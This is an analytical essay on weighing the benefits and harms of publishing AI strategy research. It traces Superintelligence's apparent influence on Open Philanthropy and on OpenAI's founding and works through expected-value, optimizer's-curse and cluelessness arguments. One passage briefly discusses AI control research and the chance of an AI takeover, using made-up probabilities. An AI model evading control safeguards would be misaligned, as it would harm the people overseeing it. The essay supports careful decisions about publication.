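- In October 2017, Bostrom gave evidence to a House of Lords committee. It later recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI, and said that applicants for research grants should have to show they understood how others might misuse their work.
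- The same month, an all-party group of members of Parliament quoted Allan Dafoe, another researcher, when it recommended paying attention to AI policy in other countries.

Committees hear many witnesses, and governments often ignore the committees' recommendations. Oxford does not show that the book, rather than the researchers' evidence, led to any of the three. The recommendation for more doctoral students in AI reduces risk only if enough of them work on safety, because more students would also speed up AI in general.

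Some of the impact the university claims also falls outside the employment dates in its own staff list. Dafoe's post there began in September 2018, almost a year after the all-party group quoted him. The university also credits its researchers, "led by Miles Brundage", with contributing to an OpenAI report of April 2020, but Brundage had left in August 2018. Both men may have had looser ties to Oxford at the time, but counting the work of past and future employees makes it easier for an institution to show impact.

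### How it influenced a funder

The evidence about philanthropy is stronger. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, committed about $115 million between 2015 and 2020 to projects on risks from advanced AI. It recommended *Superintelligence* when explaining why it chose the subject, and it told Oxford that Bostrom's work had directly informed its decisions. According to Oxford, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, named the book as one of the reasons that convinced him.

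Karnofsky's own account, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), is slightly different. He wrote that he had first come across the idea in 2007 and was puzzled that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and were not bothering to argue. He changed his mind after, among other things, getting to know AI researchers better, seeing "how *Superintelligence* was received" and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

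On this account, the reaction to the book mattered at least as much as its arguments, which Karnofsky had known in outline for seven years. The book had to be published to have this effect, because a confidential copy from Bostrom would not have shown Karnofsky whether experts could refute the arguments.

The book was only one of several causes. In its testimonial to Oxford, Open Philanthropy also gave weight to Bostrom's much older work on "astronomical waste", the enormous loss of future value if humanity fails to spread through space or does so late. The grants averaged about $20 million a year. If the book led Open Philanthropy to begin making them one year earlier, its effect was about $20 million in additional grants, not the whole $115 million.

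Karnofsky's account is fairly credible, since he was explaining why he had abandoned a sceptical position and admitted that he might have been wrong to do so. However, a grant reduces risk only if the work it pays for does, and it uses money that could have gone elsewhere. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million, about a quarter of the total, to OpenAI. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count that grant as a harm.

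### The founding of OpenAI

Critics, with two prominent readers in mind, say that *Superintelligence* and related writing drew founders and money into building the systems these works warned about.

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* soon after it appeared and told his followers that "we need to be super careful with AI". Brundage reported in a 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that Musk had since given $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time, called the book "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He also wrote that year about the rewards of superintelligence, and NonZero Newsletter quotes his hope that it could help people upload their minds and "live forever in computers".

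On 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email that later came out in court and appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* on LessWrong. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, he proposed that the project create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

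One commenter on the emails wrote that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The timing fits the critics' case, but Altman's email does not mention the book, and he could have distrusted Google without reading it.

A later email echoes Bostrom more closely. In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, reminded Musk that their goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one. This resembles Bostrom's scenario of a single project taking control of the world, although a competitor might say the same about any rival that was well ahead.

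Altman has publicly credited a different writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had been warning about superintelligent AI since long before Bostrom's book. In a February 2023 Twitter post, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

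This is the most direct statement from a founder, but Altman made it during a public quarrel. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming end. Altman's reply that Yudkowsky had caused what he feared was a good retort whether or not it was accurate, and Altman did not say which writings had mattered. Yudkowsky seems to share the view that the outcome was bad, since he has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival".

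The claim about DeepMind has some support. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the company's founders to their first funder. He could have done this without publishing anything, but both sides may have known him through his writing, in which case it deserves some of the credit or blame.

*Superintelligence* had no part in DeepMind's creation. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* (Tom's Hardware) notes that DeepMind was founded in 2010, four years before the book was published, and suggests that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for founding OpenAI.

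Musk gave another explanation under oath in 2026. According to The Indian Express's *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and decided on an open-source nonprofit.

Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable purpose, so a story about its noble origins helped his case. The jury rejected his claims (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether the story is true. The date of the quarrel is also uncertain. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, placed it in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. *The New York Times* placed it at a birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had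 proposed the project.

### Whether they would have built AI anyway

The usual reply to the critics is that these men would have gone into AI without encouragement from philosophers. Musk's interest in AI is older than the book. As a student, some 20 years earlier, he had listed it among the five things that would most affect humanity's future, alongside the internet, sustainable energy, space exploration and rewriting the human genetic code. He has since started businesses in several of these fields, and in 2023 he launched a second AI company, xAI. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), the judge in his case remarked that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in exactly the same field as OpenAI.

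Musk would therefore quite likely have backed some AI project without reading Bostrom. It is less clear that Altman would have, because his first proposal came three months after he praised the book.

Defenders of the book add that without such warnings the founders might have cared less about safety. If Musk had never read Bostrom, he might have started a laboratory that took no precautions, or a company with no interest in safety might have developed advanced AI. OpenAI's history provides some evidence for this. It began as a nonprofit with safety among its stated aims, and it attracted employees who took the risk of catastrophe very seriously. Several of them later left to found Anthropic, partly because they thought Altman did not take that risk seriously enough. The new company was more concerned with safety, but it also added a competitor to the race to build advanced AI.

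Musk's record counts against the defenders. If fear of AI has twice led him to join the race to build it, that fear may not have made anyone safer.

The two parts of the reply have to be weighed together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the book did 5 units of good if the founders would have entered the field anyway, because it made them more careful, and 30 units of harm if they would otherwise have stayed out, because it created an additional competitor. With an 80% chance that they would have entered anyway, the expected effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 units. With a 90% chance, it is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = +1.5 units. The expected effect is zero at about 86%. Nobody can estimate that probability to within a few points from some emails, a tweet and testimony given eleven years later, so it is unclear from this evidence whether the effect is positive or negative.

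The ideas in *Superintelligence* were already available. Brundage mentions a 2008 conference paper on the basic drives of AI systems, a 2012 edited volume and a popular 2013 book by the journalist James Barrat. He thought *Superintelligence* much clearer and more rigorous than any of them. Its main contribution was probably to make an existing argument respectable, which is what Karnofsky had been waiting for. That respectability may also have helped Altman, who wanted to recruit top researchers and needed them to believe that general AI was a serious project. It would be inconsistent to credit the book with Open Philanthropy's grants but deny that it played any part in OpenAI on the grounds that its ideas were already available.

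Brundage's review also helps explain why admirers of the book drew such different conclusions from it. He found the chapters on what society should do clear but "fairly abstract". Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but said little about which were which. He stressed collaboration between AI projects without explaining how to achieve it among competing companies. Brundage's complaint deserves particular weight because he otherwise admired the book and joined Bostrom's institute the following year.

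Readers who accepted the danger therefore had to come up with their own plan. OpenAI's founders decided that the best protection was to spread AI widely. "We think probably many is good," Musk said in an interview, referring to the number of AIs. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a sceptical essay, quoted the interview within days of OpenAI's launch. Bostrom later warned that sharing source code helps less careful developers catch up. If he had published a specific proposal in 2014, such as a joint project between companies, Altman might have considered it before a Manhattan Project of his own.

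Other readers took away less than Bostrom intended. Brundage complained about newspaper articles that claimed to refute the book by listing things AI could not yet do, although Bostrom's point was that safety research might need decades of preparation. One commenter on LessWrong said the book had made it harder to think clearly about AI because it drew many distinctions and made few claims. Both are examples of strategic confusion, though less consequential than founding a company.

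The grants are much better documented than any influence *Superintelligence* had on OpenAI, but OpenAI probably had much larger consequences. Even a small share of responsibility for its founding could outweigh everything Oxford listed, for good or ill. It is therefore reasonable to think the book was beneficial, but nobody has demonstrated it.

### Three works with smaller audiences

The same Oxford institute published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on AI as separate services, in January 2019. Drexler argues that developers could automate even AI research without building a single agent that pursues its own goals. Rozendal judged the report's expected value to be positive a few months later. It had hardly had time to affect anything by then, so he was predicting its effects.

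The traceable uses of Drexler's report are by other researchers. They debated it at length on the Alignment Forum. Joe Carlsmith also took up its argument in a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy of whether AI systems might seek power, when he considered whether developers would have good reasons to build agents. An effect on developers would be harder to detect, because they also had commercial reasons to sell AI as separate services. The most plausible harm is complacency, since anyone who took Drexler to mean that companies would not build AI agents had less reason to prepare for the many they have since built.

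*The Unilateralist's Curse* has been useful mainly because it named a problem. In 2018, a Canadian team published its method for making horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA fragments. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *Horsepox synthesis: A case of the unilateralist's curse?* Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, also used the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, when advising readers not to act alone.

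Neither example shows that anybody held back a harmful publication. The paper's benefits are harder to trace than usual, because outsiders would probably never find out if it had persuaded a scientist to abandon such a publication. Critics allege that the paper will lead people with good but unpopular ideas to defer too much, and that harm would be just as hard to trace.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a 2017 workshop and has 26 authors. They described how people might use AI to attack computers, physical targets and political life. They also asked AI researchers to consider alternatives to publishing everything, such as assessing risks before publication or giving access only to selected groups.

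The clearest sign of influence is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 a year later, for fear of much the same misuse. Brundage, the report's first author, had by then moved to OpenAI, and he and co-author Jack Clark worked on that release. The connection is easy to trace because the same people wrote the advice and followed it, but this also weakens the evidence, since they might have acted the same way if the report had not been published. Similarly, Oxford counted OpenAI's promise to adopt several recommendations from a 2020 report on making AI claims verifiable as evidence of influence, but OpenAI had led that report itself.

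Oxford lists *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* among its research but does not trace any particular policy to it. The House of Lords committee's recommendation about misuse came two months after the report and is close to it in spirit, but the university attributes the recommendation to evidence the committee had received from Bostrom and his institute. The report is also an obvious attention hazard because it catalogues possible attacks. Nobody seems to have documented an attacker who used it, but that is weak evidence that none did, since attackers do not usually disclose their sources.

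### A secret study of bomber bases

One of the most celebrated successes of strategy research was a secret study by RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. In 1951, the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter led the study, working with Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen.

The Air Force planned to move its medium-range bombers to bases near the Soviet Union in a crisis and fight from there, which would save fuel and flying time. Wohlstetter's team compared this plan with several others by how many bombers would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. The overseas bases were close to Soviet aircraft, which could destroy much of the force on the ground. The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

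According to Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966), Wohlstetter and his colleagues gave dozens of classified briefings to Air Force officers, answered objections and revised their figures. The Air Force accepted their main recommendation in late 1953, before the team had finished the full report, which is dated April 1954. The path from argument to decision is rarely this clear in strategy research.

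The study was well suited to private reporting because one organisation controlled the bases, had asked for the advice, and could act on it. Publishing the findings in 1952, when the bombers were still due to use the bases, would have shown Soviet planners which ones to attack. The case resembles a researcher reporting a software flaw to the company before telling anyone else, and it gives little guidance about problems that no single organisation can fix.

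RAND depended on Air Force contracts and had good reason to celebrate the study, so accounts of it may overstate its importance. The Air Force was already buying large numbers of tankers for in-flight refuelling, and the much longer-range B-52 bomber, which entered service in 1955, made forward bases less necessary. The study may therefore have sped up the change by only a few years. Those years mattered if there was a serious chance of a Soviet surprise attack in that period, and historians disagree about that. The saving on construction at overseas bases is easier to measure, but it was not the reason for the advice.

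Wohlstetter published the general argument in January 1959, in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He wrote that deterrence requires weapons that can still retaliate after an enemy has struck first. Many people had assumed that neither superpower would dare to attack because both had nuclear weapons. But the weapons have to survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets, all within a budget that a country can afford for years. A force that failed at any one of these steps would deter little, however large it was.

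The article became one of the most widely read works on nuclear strategy, but its effect on policy is harder to establish than that of the secret study. The Kennedy administration took office in 1961, hired several RAND analysts and strongly emphasized weapons that could survive a first strike. But the two most important of these, the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman missile in its underground silo, were both in development before the article appeared. The article probably contributed most by giving officials, journalists and scholars a common way of arguing about such weapons. That may have been valuable, because two countries whose weapons can survive a first strike have less reason to fire early in a crisis.

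The article also had critics. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had pioneered the use of mathematics in military planning, argued in 1961 that the balance was much more stable than Wohlstetter claimed, and that such warnings encouraged an arms build-up. The article appeared when Americans greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. Wohlstetter had warned that deterrence did not depend on matching the enemy's missile numbers, but his alarming account of American weakness was easy to read as an argument for more missiles. Writing about an AI race has the same problem, as the reception of *Situational Awareness* shows.

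### Why famous cases overstate the average

All of these works are famous, or at least well known among people who study strategy. People rarely cite a little-read report as an example of the value of publishing, so a list of examples will contain few works that achieved nothing, even though most strategy papers probably achieve nothing.

This makes the average benefit look too large, and it can hide harm too, because a work can fail by doing harm as well as by being ignored. Harms are also harder to trace than benefits. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and often its reasons, scholars cite one another, and parliamentary committees name their witnesses. People who use an idea to do harm have no reason to keep such records, and may not know where they got the idea. Altman's email to Musk became public because of a lawsuit, and Zawahiri's memo about biological weapons because a reporter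 happened to buy a computer in Kabul that contained it.

Judging strategy research by the papers whose effects are known can greatly overstate the value of publishing it. Suppose that of 1,000 strategy papers, 30 each do 50 units of good, 30 each do 60 units of harm, and the rest do nothing. Publishing all of them causes a net loss of 300 units, or 0.3 units per paper. If people later trace 80% of the successes but only 20% of the harms, they will know of 24 good papers and 6 bad ones, with an average value of (24 × 50 − 6 × 60) ÷ 30 = 28 units. They will wrongly conclude that publishing strategy research does a great deal of good, even though everything they know about each paper is true.

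Assessments can also understate a paper's value when its main benefit is something that did not happen. A warning that stops a reckless project leaves little evidence of its benefit, while harm is easy to notice when a famous company cites a warning as its inspiration. For most works, though, the authors, their employers and their funders know the history best, and they have more reason to look for successes than for harm.

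Karnofsky found many cases in the history of philanthropy in which people seemed to have done great good mainly by reasoning about the future, with little chance to test their ideas along the way. He thought such cases frequent and important enough to be worth imitating, "even accounting for survivorship bias". A funder who can afford many failures may be right to bet on a few large successes. But this reasoning holds only if failures do little harm beyond the money lost, and a work that helps start an arms race or inspires a reckless company does much more.

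A fairer test would choose works without regard to how they turned out. For example, a study could take every strategy report that a few institutes published in 2019, including the forgotten ones, and try to trace the effects of each. It would include interviews with people who disliked the reports as well as people who praised them, and use memos and drafts that readers wrote before seeing the work. The study would still miss most of the hidden harms, but it would show how often a published report changes anything. An author could then use that rate as a starting estimate for a new report, instead of comparing an unpublished draft with *Superintelligence*.

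## Putting the estimate together

Nobody has traced the effects of a representative set of strategy papers. An author deciding whether to publish one therefore has to estimate its value from separate judgements about what it might do. These judgements will be rough, but writing them down shows which ones the decision depends on.

### The procedure

The estimate takes five steps:

1. List the ways of releasing the work, including not releasing it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, gives several in its summaries of writing on information hazards. An author can share everything, share only part, share it with only some people, reword it so that it is harder to misuse, or hold it back while thinking further.
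2. For each option, list the ways it could do good or harm. It could improve decisions, help people who would cause harm, intensify competition, or change public opinion and policy. The effect on AI systems trained on the text is usually small enough to leave out.
3. Estimate how likely each effect is under that option, and how likely it would be if the author withheld the work. Only the difference counts.
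4. Multiply each difference by the size of the effect and add up the results, counting harms as negative. The unit can be anything, as long as it is the same for every effect.
5. Compare the options with one another as well as with withholding.

It is easy to leave something out at the second step. Nonlinear's summaries include a formula with only two terms: the increase in humanity's chance of survival from better preparation, minus the increase in risk from what bad actors learn. It omits the possibility that a rival government speeds up its own programme or that the public turns against a good proposal. The opposite mistake is to count one harm twice, for example by including the same broken treaty under both misuse and competition.

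### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has written a report on how two countries could verify an agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems. The report explains how inspectors could check data centres and lists ways a government could deceive them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Effect | Chance if published | Chance if withheld | Difference | Size | Expected value |
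|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on better inspections | 25% | 15% | 10 points | +50 | +5 |
| A state cheats without being caught | 5% | 3% | 2 points | −100 | −2 |
| Governments decide inspections cannot work, and race harder | 30% | 25% | 5 points | −20 | −1 |
| The public turns against inspections | 12% | 2% | 10 points | −5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | | +1.5 |

Publishing looks better than withholding, but the margin is small. In a sensitivity analysis, the total turns negative if publishing raises the chance of successful cheating by more than 3.5 points instead of 2, or if it raises the chance of better inspections by less than 7 points. The other two assumptions matter much less, because the effect on racing would have to reach 12.5 points, or the effect on public opinion 40 points, to change the answer. The researcher should therefore spend any remaining time on the first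 two assumptions, perhaps by asking a former weapons inspector how many of the tricks a government would already know.

The researcher could also publish the report without the list of tricks and send that list privately to the people designing the inspections, or circulate the whole report only to selected officials.

| Option | Better inspections | Cheating | Racing | Public opinion | Net value |
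|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish in full | +5 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Publish without the list | +4.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Circulate to officials | +3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +2.7 |

Circulating the report keeps only 60% of the benefit but avoids most of the harm. Full publication has a positive expected value, but the lowest of the three forms of release. A researcher who asked only whether publishing would do more good than harm would publish in full and give up 1.2 units.

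The advantage of circulating the report depends on the officials acting on it. If they delivered only 36% of the benefit of full publication, the two options would be equal. The gap between 2.5 and 2.7 is too small to mean anything, since no one can estimate these quantities to within a tenth of a unit.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A researcher who writes "2%" may think that anything from 0.5% to 8% is plausible. A simulation can account for this. The researcher gives a range for each uncertain quantity, and a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the net value, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected value. The results also show how often publishing does harm and which quantities affect the net value most.

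Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that publishing would raise the chance of successful cheating by 0.5 to 8 points, and 90% sure that cheating would do 10 to 1,000 units of harm. The middle values are still 2 points and 100 units. Suppose also that both quantities follow a lognormal distribution, in which a value more than twice the middle one is as likely as a value less than half of it. If the other estimates stay the same, the expected harm from cheating rises from 2 units to 7.6, and the value of full publication falls from +1.5 to −4.1.

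Publishing still has a positive net value in about 63% of the runs. The average is negative because a few runs are terrible, with the worst 5% contributing about half of the expected harm from cheating. A value of 1,000 is 900 above the middle value of 100, while a value of 10 is only 90 below it, so the two do not balance. An author who considers only the most typical outcome, or who publishes because things will probably go well, will miss the effect of these rare runs on the average.

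Using ranges does not always change the answer. If the researcher's original 2 points and 100 units had been averages over all possible outcomes, and the two quantities were unrelated, the expected harm would still be 2 units. The mistake was treating typical values as averages. A simulation can also allow for quantities that rise and fall together. For example, the state best able to exploit the report may also be the one that could do the most damage with a secret AI project. If high chances of cheating always went with high damage, the expected harm would be about 25 units instead of 7.6.

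The result also depends on the maximum damage the researcher assumes. If that maximum were 1,000 units, the expected harm would fall to about 6, and publishing in full would be worth −2.5.

But benefits can be unexpectedly large too, because if cheating could lead to a catastrophe, better inspections could prevent one. Suppose the researcher gives the benefit an equally wide range, from 5 to 500 units, with the same middle value of 50. The expected benefit of full publication rises from 5 to 13.3, and its net value becomes +4.2. Considering extreme outcomes on only one side therefore largely determines the answer.

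| Option | Single numbers | Wide ranges for cheating | Wide ranges for cheating and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish in full | +1.5 | −4.1 | +4.2 |
| Publish without the list | +2.5 | +1.1 | +8.6 |
| Circulate to officials | +2.7 | +2.1 | +7.1 |

The value of full publication changes sign twice across the table, but both restricted options have a higher value in every column. The comparison is more stable than the individual values because all three options depend on the same uncertain quantities. If cheating is more harmful than expected, the value of every option falls, but that of full publication falls most. This assumes that removing the list always prevents three-quarters of the cheating and loses a tenth of the benefit. Those two fractions are also guesses, but they concern the contents of the report and may be easier to judge than future relations between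 two governments.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if an author's estimates are right on average, the option with the highest estimate will usually be worth less than estimated. Some estimates are too high by chance, and options with such estimates are more likely to rank first. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose each of three ways of releasing a report is actually worth 1 unit, and the author's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the three estimates will average about 2.7 units, even though the option it describes is worth only 1. With ten such options, the highest estimate will average about 4.1 units.

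The curse can also make a harmful release look worthwhile. If each option is truly worth −1, a single estimate has a 31% chance of being positive, but the chance that at least one of three is positive is 67%. An author who keeps inventing new forms of release will eventually find one that looks worthwhile. The unilateralist's curse has the same cause, except that different people make the errors. In the inspection example, the problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because the options share most of their assumptions and so their estimates tend to be wrong together.

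One correction is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical paper, and to move the least reliable estimates furthest. If the true values of papers and the errors in estimating them are both normally distributed, the weight on the estimate should be

(variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

The rest of the weight goes to the typical value. Suppose papers are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2.7 with an error of 2 then gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and shrinks to 0.54. An estimate of 1.5 with an error of only 1 gets a weight of 0.5 and shrinks to 0.75. The second option is the better choice, although its initial estimate was much lower.

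If the typical paper does slight harm, the correction can also turn a positive estimate negative. For example, with an average of −0.3, an estimate of +1 with an error of 2 becomes −0.04. Nobody knows the true average for strategy papers, so the correction can't be calculated exactly, but an author can still distrust a high estimate that rests on little evidence.

### Attempts to put numbers on research

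These examples assume that an author can produce sensible numbers. The best evidence on this comes from two small experiments by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops ways to estimate the value of projects.

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes the first experiment, in which six researchers in the effective altruism movement valued 15 works, ranging from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding text on information theory. An app showed each researcher two works at a time, and the researcher estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

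The researchers mostly agreed on the order but disagreed widely on the size of the differences. One valued the best work at about 126,000 times the worst (5.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), and another at about 4 trillion times the worst (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 40 million.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers about neighbouring works implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. In a more extreme case, two ways of calculating the same difference gave 10 and 50,000. Sempere had hoped to treat the group's combined view as something close to the truth, but became more sceptical after seeing the results.

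Such large ratios need not be absurd. A commenter pointed out that a short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, concern an issue 1,000 times less important, and contain 1,000 times fewer new points, which together make a factor of 100 billion. But errors multiply too, so if each of the three figures were ten times too high, the result would be 1,000 times too high.

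Linch Zhang, one of the participants, said he had very little intuition about a work's value unless he had thought about it deeply. He thought most of research's impact depends on whether something specific happened, such as one funder making a different decision because of a report. An hour or two is not enough time to find that out for 15 works.

In the second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to value nine grants using two methods. One method used the same app. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared each reference grant with a year of work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In many cases, a researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap.

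The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates, which mostly agreed. Sempere took this as weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, since the researchers had shared what they knew but might also have deferred to one another. The agreement was also loose. When they divided about 100 units of value between the grants, their final ranges for one grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. These ranges overlap, but a funder would act very differently on each.

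A more basic flaw in using this method to estimate the value of publication is that ratios cannot represent harm. "Ten times as valuable" means nothing if one of the works made the world worse. Sempere had not allowed for negative values, and when some participants gave them in the second experiment, his way of combining the answers stopped working. Participants in both experiments disagreed mostly about how much good something had done, and people would probably find it even harder to agree on whether a disputed strategy paper had done good or harm.

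For important decisions, Sempere recommended setting out the steps by which a project could have an effect and estimating each one. He illustrated this with the Centre for the Governance of AI. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then happen in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. If all three happened, he thought the centre's work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

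Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points, although Sempere printed 0.081. He then replaced the figures with ranges and reported 0.52 points, but his ranges give about 0.05. He concluded that the ranges had raised the estimate about sixfold, when they had lowered it to about a third, partly because he had become less optimistic about the centre's effect. These errors lend some support to his recommendation, because readers can find them, whereas nobody could check the claim that one work is 33 times as valuable as another.

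Sempere estimated that the second experiment took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours of work per grant. An author who has spent months on a report can spare that time. In the inspection example, an author could ask three or four people to estimate separately how much publishing would raise the chance of successful cheating. If their answers ranged from 0.6 to 6 points, the value of full publication would range from +2.9 to −2.5, and the author could ask them why their estimates differed.

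### Whether anyone can know the sign

A publication will have consequences for centuries, and nobody can foresee most of them. Some philosophers argue that this leaves authors with no idea whether the total effect will be good or bad, and they consider this a more basic problem than bad guesses.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates two versions of the problem. In simple cases, there is no reason to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option over the other. Publishing a report might delay a reader by a minute and change whom she meets, which could lead to the birth of a saint or a tyrant. Withholding the report could do the same. Greaves argues that it is reasonable to treat these possibilities as equally likely, so they make no difference to the decision.

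In complex cases, there are serious reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. The inspection report might make a treaty possible, or it might convince governments that every treaty will fail. These possibilities are not symmetric, so the author cannot assume they cancel out. Most doubts about publishing strategy research are of this kind. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is an even bigger problem than she thought.

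In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) bases a stronger argument on possibilities that nobody has thought of. He points out that people can describe the future only in broad categories, such as "AI systems take over", which cover outcomes of very different value. They also miss some possibilities entirely, and the ones they do think of may be a biased sample. For instance, people who like taking action may find it easier to imagine how their plans will help.

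DiGiovanni therefore represents an action's value as a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of them. This is close to the maximality rule, which Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* uses to question many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which develops safeguards that should work even if an AI has harmful goals. In one version, the research makes a takeover by AI systems 2 percentage points less likely and a lasting future run by benevolent people 1 point more likely. If the takeover is worth 0.7 on his scale and the benevolent future 2, the research is worth +0.0058. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people turn out to be unusually stubborn about ethics, the research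 is worth −0.0122. In another version, the research makes a takeover more likely, for example by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers, and he argues that nobody has good enough reasons to rule out either a positive or a negative value.

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. His later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

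Cluelessness is not a reason to withhold a report rather than publish it, because withholding it also has consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni states that he gives inaction no special status.

One reply to DiGiovanni is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. He answers that not knowing which way they point does not mean they balance exactly. He adds that each newly discovered consideration should change what people expect of the others. A commenter says people should then simply update their estimates in the direction of the new information. DiGiovanni replies that the information points in several directions and does not determine how far to move.

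Other critics say that people have to choose something, so they might as well follow their best guess. They also say that forecasters do better than chance even on hard political questions. DiGiovanni accepts that people must choose but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for their choice. He also doubts that success in forecasting elections or wars carries over to forecasting the total consequences of an action, because nobody has ever been able to check a guess about those.

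The critics seem right that DiGiovanni's argument has less force for more immediate questions. An inspector who warns that a certain trick would work relies on knowledge of particular machines and buildings. An author of strategy research also takes the goal of reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe as given, and so does not have to work out whether a future run by people would be better than one run by machines. That removes one of the two sources of doubt in DiGiovanni's example. The other remains, because the report might still increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

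In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* reports that it attracted 76 essays and the judges had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the replies fail, because the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with some of his main points. Several essays proposed ways to choose even when no option is best on every estimate.

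The winning essay suggested keeping only the options that are best under at least one reasonable set of estimates. In the inspection example, if the three columns of the earlier table are the only reasonable sets, this rules out withholding the report and publishing it in full. Circulating it to officials is best in two columns, and publishing it without the list is best in the third. One judge objected that an option can be best on one set of estimates and terrible on others, so passing this test is only weak support for it.

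In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding argued that one option can be better than another to a degree. Under the maximality rule, a single dissenting estimate out of thousands makes two options impossible to compare. He found this implausible, especially since nobody can say exactly which estimates count as reasonable. One possible measure he gave is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths.

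For the same table, this measure gives publishing without the list a score of 0.61 against full publication, which is fairly strong support. Full publication scores only 0.01 against withholding. The judges objected that the ends of the ranges may be so vague that the midpoints mean little, and that adding the same background events to both options can reverse the result. Vinding replied that the maximality rule has worse consequences.

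A third group of essays defended "bracketing", or basing a decision only on the consequences one is not clueless about. For example, an author might consider treaty negotiations over the next few years and set aside the distant future. DiGiovanni thought one of these essays made real progress, but he doubted that the most defensible forms of bracketing would give practical advice. Even a donation to a malaria charity seems likely to help some people in the far future and harm others.

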